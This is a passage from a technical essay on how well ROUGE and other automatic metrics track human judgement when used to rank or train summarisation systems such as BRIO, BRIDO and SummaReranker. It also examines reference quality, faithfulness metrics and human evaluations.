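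BRIO used as a generator falls between these cases. Its fixed candidate pool and word-by-word loss keep the new model close to the old one, but a second round of training starts from the model the first round produced, so the original pool no longer limits it.

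## How well ROUGE tracks human judgement among close candidates

To validate a metric, researchers ask people to rate a set of summaries and measure how closely the metric's scores agree with the ratings. The measured agreement depends heavily on which scores they compare. For a system-level correlation, they average each summariser's scores over all articles and compare the averages across summarisers. A global correlation pools every summary of every article. A within-document correlation, the kind that matters for a ranker, compares only summaries of the same article.

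A global correlation can be high even when the within-document correlation is negative, as in these invented scores:

| Summary | ROUGE-1 | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Article 1, candidate A | 50 | 4.4 |
| Article 1, candidate B | 48 | 4.6 |
| Article 2, candidate A | 30 | 2.4 |
| Article 2, candidate B | 28 | 2.6 |

The global correlation is 0.98 because both candidates for the first article do well on ROUGE and human judgement. Yet for each article, the candidate with the higher ROUGE score is the worse one.

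System-level correlations make a metric look more reliable than it is on individual articles, because averaging cancels out errors. Suppose a metric prefers the better system's summary on 55 per cent of articles and its errors are independent. The probability that it favours the better system on a majority of articles is about 82 per cent over 100 articles and close to 100 per cent over 1,000. The metric is good enough for comparing two systems, but a selector that followed it would still choose the worse of two summaries for 45 per cent of articles.

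### Correlation across systems

Many of these studies report Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. If P is the number of pairs that the metric and the human raters put in the same order and Q is the number they put in opposite orders, then, leaving ties aside,

$$\tau = \frac{P-Q}{P+Q}$$

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) collected ratings that later studies have often reused. Three experts and five crowd workers rated 16 systems' summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, on a scale from 1 to 5, for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The crowd workers' scores had almost no correlation with the experts', so the comparison with metrics uses only the experts' scores. The last row of the table shows the average length of the passages that a summary copies from the article, which is computed without the reference.

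| System-level τ with experts | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Length of copied passages | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

A τ of 0.41 means that ROUGE-1 and the experts ranked about 71 per cent of system pairs in the same order. The comparison used 11 references per article, whereas a ranker's training data usually has one.

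The copying statistic does as well as ROUGE-2 on coherence and relevance, and better on consistency. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that metrics matching longer word sequences track consistency because most of the systems copied heavily, and copied text is rarely false. If so, part of the correlation comes from differences in how much the systems copy. The correlation could be much weaker among candidates from one generator, which probably copy to a similar degree. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) warns of this kind of confounding, in which a metric can correlate highly with ratings of a quality without measuring it.

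### When the scores are close

The SummEval systems differ widely in quality, so many pairs are easy to order. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) recalculated τ on SummEval's relevance ratings and on a second set, REALSumm, which covers 25 systems. They used only pairs of systems whose ROUGE-1 scores differed by at most half a point, the average improvement that summarisation papers were reporting on CNN/DailyMail.

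| Pairs of systems | SummEval | REALSumm |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Within 0.5 ROUGE-1 | 0.08 | 0.0 |

ROUGE-1 did little or no better than chance at ranking close systems. This estimate is rough because only about a fifth of the SummEval pairs, some 24, were that close. The human ratings are also too noisy to separate similar systems reliably, and this noise lowers the correlation however good the metric is. Deutsch and colleagues call these their best estimates and don't treat them as conclusive. They also point out that ROUGE usually ranks systems correctly when their scores differ by five to ten points.

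Neighbouring candidates in the SimCLS sets were further apart, by about 1.4 points, but each score comes from a single summary, so the noise isn't averaged out over thousands of articles.

A simple model explains why ROUGE agrees less with human judgement when candidates are similar. In this model, the metric is quality plus an independent error. If the candidates become more alike in quality while the error stays the same size, the error accounts for more of the differences in score. *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range* (Peyrard, 2019) reports that, on data from two shared tasks in 2008 and 2009, ROUGE-2 had a τ of 0.39 with people's overall scores for summaries on the same topic. Under a joint normal distribution, this corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.58. The roughly 50 summaries per topic came from systems of very different quality.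 In the model, halving the spread of quality lowers the correlation from 0.58 to 0.33, and halving it again lowers it to 0.17.

The correlation of 0.3 between ROUGE and quality used to illustrate the theory of best-of-n is therefore a reasonable guess for similar candidates. However, none of the studies described here measured the correlation between ROUGE and human ratings across many candidates from one generator.

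### Disagreement between metrics

Peyrard's main experiment studied close candidates without human ratings. A search program optimised summaries for each of five metrics in turn, producing about 1,760 summaries per topic that ranged from random to nearly optimal. Peyrard then kept those that beat a standard baseline on at least one metric, about 102 per topic, and compared the metrics with one another.

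| Agreement with ROUGE-2 (τ) | All generated summaries | Summaries from the shared tasks | Top-scoring summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.71 | 0.53 | −0.19 |
| ROUGE with word embeddings | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Divergence between word-pair frequencies | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.28 |

Among the best summaries, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L disagreed more often than they agreed, so at least one of them must be a poor guide to quality there, although the data can't show which. Peyrard's selection method probably exaggerates the disagreement. A summary qualified for the top group by doing well on any one metric, so the group excludes summaries that did badly on all of them, which lowers the correlations.

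Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, repeated the experiment and extended it to CNN/DailyMail. They divided each document's summaries into thirds by average score and measured agreement within each third. On CNN/DailyMail, the τ between ROUGE-1 and BERTScore, a metric that compares word meanings using a neural network, was 0.72 over the full range. Within the bottom, middle and top thirds it was 0.38, 0.45 and 0.40. The metrics disagreed in any narrow range, so high quality was not the cause of the disagreement. This is more worrying for a ranker than disagreement only among good summaries, because its candidates are often close together whether they are good or bad.

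### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies mostly rate summaries written by large language models, and ROUGE does worse on these. *References Matter* (2025) compares the older SummEval systems with four language models that summarised 48 documents in 12 genres. Three trained students rated the new summaries on the SummEval criteria. For single summaries, the metrics correlated weakly or not at all with the ratings in both datasets, and the correlations were generally lower for the language models. Adding references raised the correlations for the older systems but not for the language models.

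The broadest recent comparison, *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested 14 metrics on seven datasets with over 1,500 rated summaries of news, scientific, governmental and legal texts. ROUGE and BLEU had weak or negative correlations with human judgement, while evaluators based on language models had substantially higher ones. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) reports a typical correlation of about 0.4 for word-overlap metrics on summarisation, compared with over 0.9 for the best learned metrics in translation between widely used languages.

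*Information Satisfaction* (Cachola, Kriz and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a ranker's task. Twenty volunteers, including researchers and nurses, submitted questions from their own work and compared four summaries of the same retrieved abstracts for each question. Two language models each wrote one summary with a description of the volunteer and one without. Overlap metrics and language-model judges both agreed poorly with the volunteers' choices. However, the volunteers were judging whether a summary met their own needs, which depends partly on facts about them that no general-purpose ranker receives.

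The same paper tests metrics on altered summaries. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L fell, as they should, when unrelated sentences were added, but they also changed steadily when a language model made a summary longer or shorter while keeping its content. ROUGE scores also tended to fall as a summary was rebuilt sentence by sentence. Scoring each partial summary against the complete original would make F1 rise instead, because precision stays at 1 while recall increases. It would be unwise to rely on this finding without knowing how the scores were combined.

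*Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020) reports that metrics' correlations with human judgement are much lower for individual summaries than for whole systems. On one set of extractive summaries, however, most metrics were better at judging individual summaries than systems. A system-level correlation therefore can't be converted into a within-document one by applying a standard reduction.

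### A direct measurement of the gap

Landesberg's test of a language model as judge gives the clearest measurement of the difference between global and within-document agreement, though it does not involve ROUGE. GPT-5, as the judge, scored four answers to each prompt from 0 to 100. Three came from one 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with one of the three written under different instructions, and the fourth came from a larger Llama model. Each answer also had a stored reference rating that stood in for its true quality.

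The judge's correlation was 0.47 globally but 0.27 within prompts, and it captured only 21 per cent of the possible gain. It picked the best answer 31.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for a random choice.

The variation in the two sets of scores divides as follows:

| Share of variance | Judge | Reference ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Between prompts | 74% | 81% |
| Between answers to the same prompt | 26% | 19% |

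These shares make it possible to divide the global correlation into two parts:

$$r = \sqrt{0.74 \times 0.81}\; r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{0.26 \times 0.19}\; r_{\text{within}}$$

With a within-prompt correlation of 0.27, the within-prompt term adds only 0.06 to the global correlation. The other 0.41 comes from agreement about which prompts received better answers overall. A judge with the same agreement between prompts would therefore still have a global correlation of 0.41, even if it could not tell better answers from worse ones for the same prompt.

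The mixture of candidates also affects the results. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful fifth answer to each prompt, the global correlation rose to 0.82 and the share of the gain captured rose to 67 per cent, though the judge was no better at separating the original four answers. In a smaller comparison, all five judges had a higher correlation globally than within prompts. The strongest, GPT-5.2, had a global correlation of 0.87 and a within-prompt correlation of 0.70, and captured 69 per cent of the gain.

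Ties explain part of the original judge's weakness. It used only about 20 different scores, and in about 99 per cent of prompts at least two answers shared the top one, which left the final choice largely to chance. Landesberg then gave the judge 7,000 pairs of answers and asked directly which answer in each pair was better:

| Method, choosing between two answers | Ties | Share of possible gain captured |
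|---|---|---|
| Scoring each answer separately | 59.8% | 21.1% |
| Comparing the two directly | 3.9% | 61.2% |

When separate scoring gave two answers the same score but one had a higher reference rating, direct comparison picked the higher-rated answer 78.5 per cent of the time. The judge could evidently distinguish many answers it had scored equally. The figures for both methods are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer. Direct comparison's advantage also disappeared in a stricter test, in which each of four answers was compared with every other. GPT-5 captured 68.6 per cent of the gain by direct comparison and 79.8 per cent by separate scoring, though this test used only 40 prompts.

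The problem with ties probably doesn't carry over to ROUGE rankers, because both ROUGE and a ranker's output take many different values. The problem with global correlation plausibly does, because some articles are easier to summarise and some references are easier to match, which shifts the scores of all an article's candidates together. Landesberg's closest match to a ranker's situation is a pilot with 24 prompts and four answers to each from a single model. The correlation was 0.70 globally and 0.29 within prompts, and selection captured 2.2 per cent of the possible gain. With so few prompts, that last figure could easily have been quite different.

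### How good the references are

All of these comparisons assume that resembling the reference is desirable. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, checked this by having people rate references and model summaries without knowing which was which. For 100 articles each from CNN/DailyMail and XSum, three annotators judged whether each summary was faithful and rated its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5.

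| Dataset and source of summaries | Faithful | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail: references | 84% | 3.20 | 3.94 |
| CNN/DailyMail: PEGASUS, trained on the references | 97% | 3.93 | 4.38 |
| CNN/DailyMail: Instruct Davinci, given only an instruction | 99% | 4.15 | 4.60 |
| XSum: references | 37% | 4.13 | 3.00 |
| XSum: PEGASUS, trained on the references | 57% | 4.73 | 3.85 |
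| XSum: Instruct Davinci, given only an instruction | 97% | 4.41 | 4.28 |

Most of the systems scored better than the references on all three qualities. The experts in SummEval also rated the CNN/DailyMail references below BART's summaries, with 3.26 against 4.18 for coherence and 3.77 against 4.25 for relevance. SimCLS therefore learned to rank BART's candidates by how closely they resembled these lower-rated references.

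The ratings are low because nobody wrote these references as stand-alone summaries. The CNN/DailyMail references are bullet points that a program joined into a paragraph, sometimes with links to other stories, and they may have worked well beside the article on a news site. An XSum reference is the opening sentence of a BBC article. The dataset removes that sentence from the text that the summariser receives, so any fact that appears only there has no support in the source.

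Zhang and colleagues obtained better references by paying six freelance writers to summarise 50 articles from each dataset in about 50 words. Annotators judged 93 per cent of a sample of these summaries faithful and rated them 4.39 for coherence and 4.26 for relevance, close to the scores of Instruct Davinci. In direct comparisons, annotators preferred the writers and the model equally often overall, but individual annotators had consistent and opposite preferences. Agreement between them was only 0.07, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Because readers disagree this much about close summaries, a ranker cannot agree strongly with all of them.

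A poor reference would mislead even a metric that recognised every paraphrase. Suppose a reference states four facts, three from the article and one without support there. A metric that matches facts perfectly and combines precision and recall into F1 would score three candidates as follows:

| Candidate | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three supported facts and the unsupported one | 4/4 | 4/4 | 1.00 |
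| Three supported facts | 3/3 | 3/4 | 0.86 |
| Three supported facts and another important fact from the article | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.75 |

ROUGE ranks the unfaithful candidate first and the most informative faithful one last. A metric based on meaning would rank them in the same order.

Zhang and colleagues' correlations fit this account. On CNN/DailyMail, where the references were fairly relevant, ROUGE-L had a system-level τ of 0.72 with relevance. On XSum, where the references were unfaithful, ROUGE-L had a τ of −0.27 with faithfulness, so systems with more overlap tended to be less faithful. BERTScore did about as badly, at −0.23. When they recalculated ROUGE-L for the same candidates using the freelance writers' summaries as references, its correlation with faithfulness became much more positive, an improvement that came from the change of references.

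A ranker learns more from faults in the references when those faults follow a pattern. An odd detail in a single reference is mostly noise. But if references regularly include specific details that the article doesn't support, the ranker can learn to favour candidates with such details, whether or not they are true. In a related effect, the share of Instruct Davinci's summaries that annotators judged faithful fell from 97 to 77 per cent when Zhang and colleagues gave it five XSum references as examples to follow.

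Even with good references, ROUGE scores would depend heavily on chance. *References Matter* scored each human-written summary in SummEval against the other human summaries of the same article. The highest- and lowest-scoring summaries of an article were about 35 ROUGE-1 points apart on average, even though each was scored on its closest match among the others.

### Outputs that nobody optimised for ROUGE

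The correlation between ROUGE and human judgement depends on which outputs are scored. In validation studies, the outputs come from systems built for many purposes and by many methods. A few of the SummEval systems used ROUGE as a reward in training, but the published correlations pool them with all the others. A system trained on ROUGE may increase its overlap with the reference summaries without improving quality, and a correlation measured beforehand does not show how often this will happen.

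Selecting summaries by ROUGE can lower their quality even when ROUGE correlates highly with human judgement across existing systems, and a weak correlation among close candidates doesn't show that it has. Testing for this harm requires human ratings of the summaries a ROUGE-trained system outputs and of those the same generator would have produced without that training. Peyrard's search program produced summaries optimised for ROUGE, but nobody rated them.

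## Tests with a different metric from the one used in training

Human ratings are expensive, so researchers usually start by training a system on one metric and scoring its summaries with another. If only the training metric rises, the system has learned something specific to that metric. If both rise, it has learned something the two metrics have in common, which may not be quality.

A held-out measure is one not used in training or selection. Finding one is harder for a ranker such as SummaReranker, which learns from several metrics at once, or for a system trained on a language model's judgments, which must be tested with a different judge.

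### From ROUGE to BERTScore and back

Liu and colleagues ran this check in both directions, training the BRIO generator once with candidates sorted by ROUGE and once with candidates sorted by BERTScore. BERTScore compares word meanings, so it can give a synonym nearly full credit, while ROUGE gives it none.

| System on CNN/DailyMail | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 44.29 | 21.17 | 27.38 |
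| BRIO, candidates sorted by ROUGE | 47.78 | 23.55 | 32.11 |
| BRIO, candidates sorted by BERTScore | 47.53 | 23.22 | 32.59 |

The versions trained on ROUGE and on BERTScore both beat BART on every metric. Training on ROUGE raised BERTScore by 4.73 points, which is 91 per cent of the 5.21 points gained by training on BERTScore. Training on BERTScore produced 93 per cent of the ROUGE-1 gain that training on ROUGE did. Liu and colleagues infer that the improvement "is not from exploiting the potential weaknesses of individual metrics".

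This claim is well supported for individual metrics. If BRIO had learned to collect matching words at the expense of meaning, BERTScore should have stayed flat or fallen. The BERTScore result is the original paper's best evidence against over-optimisation, and it could reasonably satisfy a reader who worries only about exact word matching.

### Two metrics with the same reference

However, ROUGE and BERTScore both compare a summary with the same reference, so a fault in the reference affects both scores. Suppose each metric is the sum of three independent, normally distributed parts: the summary's quality, its resemblance to the reference in ways unrelated to quality, and an error specific to that metric. The metrics share the first two parts. If selection raises one metric by one point, the other rises on average by a fraction of a point, equal to the fraction of the first metric's variance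 that comes from the two shared parts.

| Share of variance from quality | From irrelevant resemblance | From the metric's own error | Rise in the other metric | Rise due to quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Switching the metric would give the same result in both rows, with about nine tenths of the gain carrying over. Agreement between ROUGE and BERTScore can show that a gain does not come only from matching exact words. To conclude that the summaries are better, one also has to know that the references are good summaries.

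*Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that such metrics share the faults of their references. The study took existing human ratings of summaries and recomputed three metrics after replacing the dataset's references with summaries by a 72-billion-parameter language model. The third metric, BLEURT, also uses a fine-tuned language model to compare texts. The table gives the rank correlation τ across systems on XSum, where the original references are coherent but often unfaithful.

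| Agreement with human ratings (τ) | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, original references | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Relevance, model-written references | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Coherence, original references | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Coherence, model-written references | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

All three metrics measured relevance much better and coherence somewhat worse. Changing the references mattered more than changing the metric. With the original XSum references, all five metrics that Zhang and colleagues tested correlated negatively with faithfulness, so a majority vote among them would have been no safer than ROUGE alone.

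The phrase "click here" looks like a counterexample, because BRIO, unlike BART, did not learn it from its references. Only 103 of the test articles contain the phrase, so at least 228 of the 331 references that use it have no basis for it in the article.

But those 331 are only about 3 per cent of the references, so the phrase usually lowers a candidate's ROUGE score. Training on ROUGE therefore tends to remove habits that are rare in the references, whether or not they are harmful. A harmful habit found in most references would remain, and training might strengthen it.

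### Checking the summary against the article

A more demanding test uses metrics that compare the summary with the article rather than the reference. Two groups have applied such metrics to BRIO. *Improving Factuality of Abstractive Summarization without Sacrificing Summary Quality* (Dixit, Wang and Chen, 2023) used FactCC, a classifier that predicts whether a summary is consistent with the article, and DAE, which checks whether the article supports each grammatical link between words in the summary.

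*BRIDO* (Lee, Goka and Ko, 2025) used QAFactEval and G-Eval. QAFactEval generates questions about the names and other key phrases in a summary, has a second model answer them from the article, and compares the answers with what the summary states. Its exact-match score requires the answer to use the same words as the summary, and another score records whether the article contains an answer to the question. G-Eval uses GPT-4 to rate, from 1 to 5, how consistent the summary is with the article.

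| Measure on CNN/DailyMail | BART | BRIO | References |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 49.07 | 30.35 | not reported |
| DAE error (lower is better) | 0.049 | 0.093 | not reported |
| QAFactEval, exact match | 66.2 | 50.7 | 33.4 |
| QAFactEval, answerable | 97.1 | 92.4 | 85.2 |
| G-Eval consistency | 4.42 | 4.45 | 4.43 |

BRIO had higher ROUGE and BERTScore results than BART but did worse on every other measure except G-Eval. We would expect this if training on ROUGE had made the summaries more like the references but less faithful. The changes on XSum were smaller but mostly in the same direction. FactCC fell from 24.33 to 21.47 and exact match from 11.5 to 10.5, while G-Eval rose from 3.62 to 3.70.

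Lee and colleagues expected BRIO to reduce unsupported statements, but it increased them, which they attribute to the references. The references had the lowest QAFactEval scores on both datasets, and BRIO scored between them and the base model. In opinion pieces, for instance, the reference may begin with the author's name, which is not in the article text given to the model.

These results are for BRIO as a generator. Neither group tested it as a ranker, which would have stayed closer to BART.

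### Less copying or less faithful?

Article-based metrics also have a weakness, because they tend to score copied text higher. In the earlier example of a council that approved a bridge, suppose the summary is "Councillors voted for the bridge". QAFactEval might generate the question "Who voted for the bridge?" The article's answer would be "the council", which fails the exact-match test against "Councillors" although the summary is true. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that QAFactEval favours extractive summaries and think this explains much of BART's lead.

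BRIO copies less from the article than BART does. Liu and colleagues counted novel bigrams, the pairs of adjacent words in a summary that do not occur together in the article. Novel bigrams made up 9.2 per cent of the bigrams in BART's summaries, 23.8 per cent in BRIO's and 48.7 per cent in the references. BRIO's advantage over BART was also larger on articles whose references contained more new wording, which suggests that BRIO had partly learned to rephrase the way the references do.

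The published averages show how far BRIO moved from BART towards the references:

| Measure on CNN/DailyMail | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|
| Novel bigrams | 37% |
| QAFactEval, exact match | 47% |
| QAFactEval, answerable | 39% |

The similar shares fit either explanation. BRIO's summaries may have become more like the references only in wording, which the metrics then penalised, or they may also have picked up the references' unsupported statements. The second explanation is harder to dismiss because the share of unanswerable questions rose from 2.9 to 7.6 per cent, and a paraphrase should usually leave a question answerable. However, the answering model can also fail on a question because its wording is unfamiliar.

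One remedy is to adjust the metric for copying. *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) reports each factuality score alongside a version adjusted for how little the summary copies. Dixit and colleagues report an adjusted FactCC score for BART and for their own system, but not for BRIO, which would be the most useful comparison.

Human judgements give a rough idea of the size of the effect. Zhang and colleagues' annotators judged 94 per cent of BRIO's CNN/DailyMail summaries faithful, compared with 97 per cent for PEGASUS. With 100 articles, a three-point difference could easily be chance, and BRIO did not start from PEGASUS on this dataset. It did on XSum, where the annotators judged 58 per cent of BRIO's summaries faithful and 57 per cent of PEGASUS's. If training on ROUGE reduced faithfulness, the loss was probably much smaller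 than the fall in exact match suggests.

The flat G-Eval scores are weaker evidence in BRIO's favour than they appear. G-Eval rated the CNN/DailyMail references as consistent as BART's summaries, and it rated the XSum references slightly above PEGASUS's summaries. Human annotators found the references much less faithful than PEGASUS's summaries on both datasets. Since G-Eval missed a difference that large, it could also miss a smaller one between BART and BRIO. QAFactEval does score the references below the model summaries, as the human annotators did, though it probably exaggerates the gap.

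### Ranking candidates by agreement

If the references are the problem, one option is to rank the candidates without them. Lee and colleagues' system, BRIDO, keeps BRIO's training method but scores each candidate mainly by its overlap with the other candidates for the same article:

$$\text{score}(S_i) = \frac{1}{N-1+\alpha}\Bigl(\sum_{j \neq i} R(S_i, S_j) + \alpha\, R(S_i, S^{*})\Bigr)$$

Here N is the number of candidates, R is ROUGE, S* is the reference and α is the reference's weight. When α is zero, the reference does not affect the order, and as α grows, the order approaches BRIO's. The idea is that an article supports one version of a fact while errors can take many forms, so a candidate with an invented detail will usually agree less with the other candidates. The calculation is the same as in minimum Bayes risk decoding, and it has the same weakness when most candidates make the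 same mistake.

In the initial comparison, with α at zero, BRIDO scored between BART and BRIO on CNN/DailyMail, with a ROUGE-1 of 45.81 and an exact match of 60.6. Its G-Eval consistency was 4.55, higher than that of either model. On XSum, its exact match was 11.7, slightly above PEGASUS's 11.5, and its G-Eval consistency rose to 3.80.

A later experiment is more informative, because Lee and colleagues changed only the weight on the reference. With 32 candidates per article, the results on CNN/DailyMail were:

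| Weight on the reference | ROUGE-1 | Exact match | G-Eval consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (α = 0) | 46.03 | 61.41 | 4.58 |
| Same as one candidate (α = 1) | 46.10 | 61.07 | 4.53 |
| Same as all the others together (α = 31) | 46.65 | 55.44 | 4.62 |
| All of it, as in BRIO | 47.21 | 55.31 | 4.52 |

ROUGE-1 rose and exact match fell as the reference was given more weight. This comparison links the fall to the reference more closely than comparing BART with BRIO does, because those two differ in many other ways. The problem of copying remains, because the systems trained with more weight on the reference may also have paraphrased more. Exact match was below BART's 66.2 even when the ranking did not use the reference, so part of the decline must have another cause, such as the additional training.

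G-Eval scores show no clear trend across the four rows. Lee and colleagues report final improvements over BRIO of 3.82 per cent on CNN/DailyMail and 6.25 per cent on XSum, but they chose the final settings by G-Eval consistency, the same score they used to report the improvement. On CNN/DailyMail the gain was 0.17 points, while the four settings in the table differ by up to 0.10. The true advantage is probably smaller than reported, and they did not test it with human raters.

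### Article-based metrics also agree with one another

The metric swap can be repeated with article-based metrics. In *Improving Factuality of Abstractive Summarization via Contrastive Reward Learning* (2023), Chern, Wang and colleagues used BRIO's loss to train three models, one on candidates sorted by ROUGE, one by DAE and one by BARTScore. BARTScore here measures the probability a language model assigns to the summary given the article. They scored every model on all three metrics. In this version of DAE, higher is better.

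| Metric used in training (CNN/DailyMail) | ROUGE-1 | BARTScore | DAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 45.75 | −1.43 | 36.28 |
| BARTScore | 41.07 | −0.78 | 88.92 |
| DAE | 42.20 | −0.80 | 89.48 |

Training on BARTScore raised DAE almost as much as training on DAE did, and the reverse was also true. By the reasoning that Liu and colleagues applied to ROUGE and BERTScore, these gains do not come from exploiting a single metric. But the two article-based metrics favour summaries that score about four points lower on ROUGE-1. Training on one metric can therefore improve another in the same family, even though the two families favour different summaries. On XSum, the article-based metrics agreed less. Training on DAE left BARTScore at −2.38, barely better than the −2.42 of the model trained on ROUGE.

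An expert annotator judged 76 per cent of the ROUGE-trained model's CNN/DailyMail summaries factual, compared with 99 per cent for each of the other two models. This suggests that the article-based metrics reflect a real difference between the models. The comparison cannot show that training on ROUGE reduced factuality, because the annotator did not rate the model before this training. Only one person did the rating, and the other two models copied more, which could account for much of the difference.

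Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) ran such a test on newer models in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*. They trained four models on pairs of similar summaries, keeping only the pairs that two article-based metrics ranked in the same order. They then tested the models with different metrics on XSum and TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts, for a total of eight combinations of model and dataset.

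FactCC and AlignScore, two faithfulness metrics not used in training, rose in all eight cases, while ROUGE-L fell. A small ChatGPT model, prompted to judge overall quality, preferred the summaries from before the training in seven of the eight. The new summaries won between 39.0 and 51.4 per cent of comparisons. When Ye and colleagues prompted the model to explain its choices, they found that the new summaries contained less detail than the preferred ones and so had less to get wrong.

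The two held-out faithfulness metrics could therefore agree even when the summaries had become worse in some other way that matters to a reader. Conversely, BRIO's lower scores on FactCC and QAFactEval do not show that its summaries were worse overall, since they may have improved in coverage or readability.

### Scientific and clinical summaries

All of these tests use news, except the one on Reddit posts. In *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?*, Adams, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) applied BRIO's loss to long documents, namely hospital records, chemistry papers and biomedical papers. They sorted the candidates by a relevance score that combines ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and BERTScore, all computed against the reference. They then measured faithfulness with a combination of three article-based metrics.

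Memory limits allowed training on only four of the 20 candidates for each document, so Adams and colleagues compared 14 ways of choosing the four. The table shows results for some of these methods, averaged over the three datasets. Each figure is the change, in standard deviations, from the model before this training.

| Candidates used in training | Relevance | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.110 | +0.068 |
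| Most probable under the model | +0.128 | +0.031 |
| Lowest relevance scores | +0.100 | −0.027 |
| Longest | +0.108 | +0.009 |
| Shortest | +0.085 | +0.106 |
| Average of all 14 methods | +0.094 | +0.022 |

On average, training on relevance raised relevance with every method, but its effect on faithfulness depended on the candidates. Short candidates may have helped faithfulness because sentences late in a long summary tend to be less faithful.

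The change in faithfulness also varied around the average from one dataset to another. Faithfulness rose by 0.104 on the hospital records, where 11 of the 14 methods improved it. It hardly changed on the biomedical papers, and it fell by an average of 0.040 on the chemistry papers, where nine methods lowered it. The hospital references are the noisiest of the three, with many statements that the source does not support. Adams and colleagues suggest that training on the model's own outputs, which copy more from the source, reduced some of that noise.

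Copying also complicates these results, but in the opposite direction from BRIO on news. The relevance training made the summaries copy more in all three fields, which should have raised the faithfulness scores because all three article-based metrics correlate positively with copying. On the chemistry papers, the scores fell on average instead. BRIO's shift towards paraphrase therefore cannot be the general explanation for lower faithfulness scores after training on reference overlap.

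Adams and colleagues also tried choosing the four candidates so that the relevance and faithfulness scores ranked them as similarly as possible. The average gain in faithfulness rose to 0.151, while the gain in relevance fell to 0.049. The damage from a relevance metric therefore depends partly on whether it ranks the training examples differently from the faithfulness metric.

Finally, four chemists, all authors of the paper, marked errors in abstracts generated for 25 chemistry papers (an appendix gives the number as 50). They also ranked the three abstracts for each paper by relevance, with 1 as the best.

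| Model | Contradictions of the source | Unsupported additions | All errors | Average relevance rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 2.00 | 1.24 | 3.24 | 2.04 |
| Trained on relevance, random candidates | 1.67 | 1.43 | 3.10 | 1.85 |
| Trained on faithfulness | 1.10 | 0.81 | 1.90 | 2.12 |

The chemists found the relevance-trained abstracts slightly more relevant, with about as many errors as before, but fewer contradictions and more unsupported additions. Adams and colleagues suggest that the model may be imitating real abstracts, which sometimes bring in knowledge from outside the paper. If so, the model learned this fault from the references, but the increase is only about five errors over 25 papers, which could easily be chance.

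## Human evaluations of systems trained on ROUGE

Ravaut, Joty and Chen (*SummaReranker*, 2022) had people compare the summaries a ranker chose from PEGASUS's candidates with those PEGASUS would have output without the ranker.

### A ranker against its own generator

SummaReranker learns to recognise the best candidate, whereas SimCLS learns to rank all the candidates by ROUGE. For each metric, the highest-scoring candidate is a positive example and the others are negative, and SummaReranker learns to predict which is which. Training uses only two of the 60 candidates for each article, the best and the worst. The ranker takes the article and a candidate together as input and has a separate output for each metric. The system picks the candidate with the highest sum of predicted probabilities.

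Ravaut and colleagues also avoided training the ranker on candidates for documents that the generator had been fine-tuned on. They split the training set in half, fine-tuned one generator on each half, and used each generator to produce candidates for the other half.

The ranker, trained on three ROUGE scores, raised PEGASUS's ROUGE-1 from 44.23 to 47.16 on CNN/DailyMail, from 47.33 to 48.12 on XSum, and from 26.28 to 29.83 on Reddit TIFU, a dataset of forum posts. Three graduate students then compared 50 pairs of summaries from each dataset. Each pair consisted of PEGASUS's ordinary output and the ranker's choice, and the students picked the one they thought was more faithful to the source or declared a tie.

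On CNN/DailyMail, human evaluators chose the ranker's summary in 49 per cent of judgements and PEGASUS's own in 32 per cent. On XSum, they chose the ranker's in 30 per cent and PEGASUS's in 28 per cent, with 42 per cent ties. On the Reddit posts, they chose the ranker's in 58 per cent, so they chose PEGASUS's in at most 42 per cent.

The CNN/DailyMail result corresponds to 74 wins for the ranker's choice in 122 judgements, excluding ties. If the judgements were independent, chance alone would produce a split this uneven about 2 per cent of the time. But the three students judged the same 50 articles, so the judgements were not independent and the evidence is weaker. With each tie counted as half a win, the ranker's choice won 59 per cent of the time. In the normal model of best-of-n selection, this implies a correlation of 0.15 to 0.18 between the ranker's score and the students' judgements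 of faithfulness, about twice the illustrative figure of 0.075. With only 50 articles, the true correlation could easily be close to zero or twice as high as this estimate.

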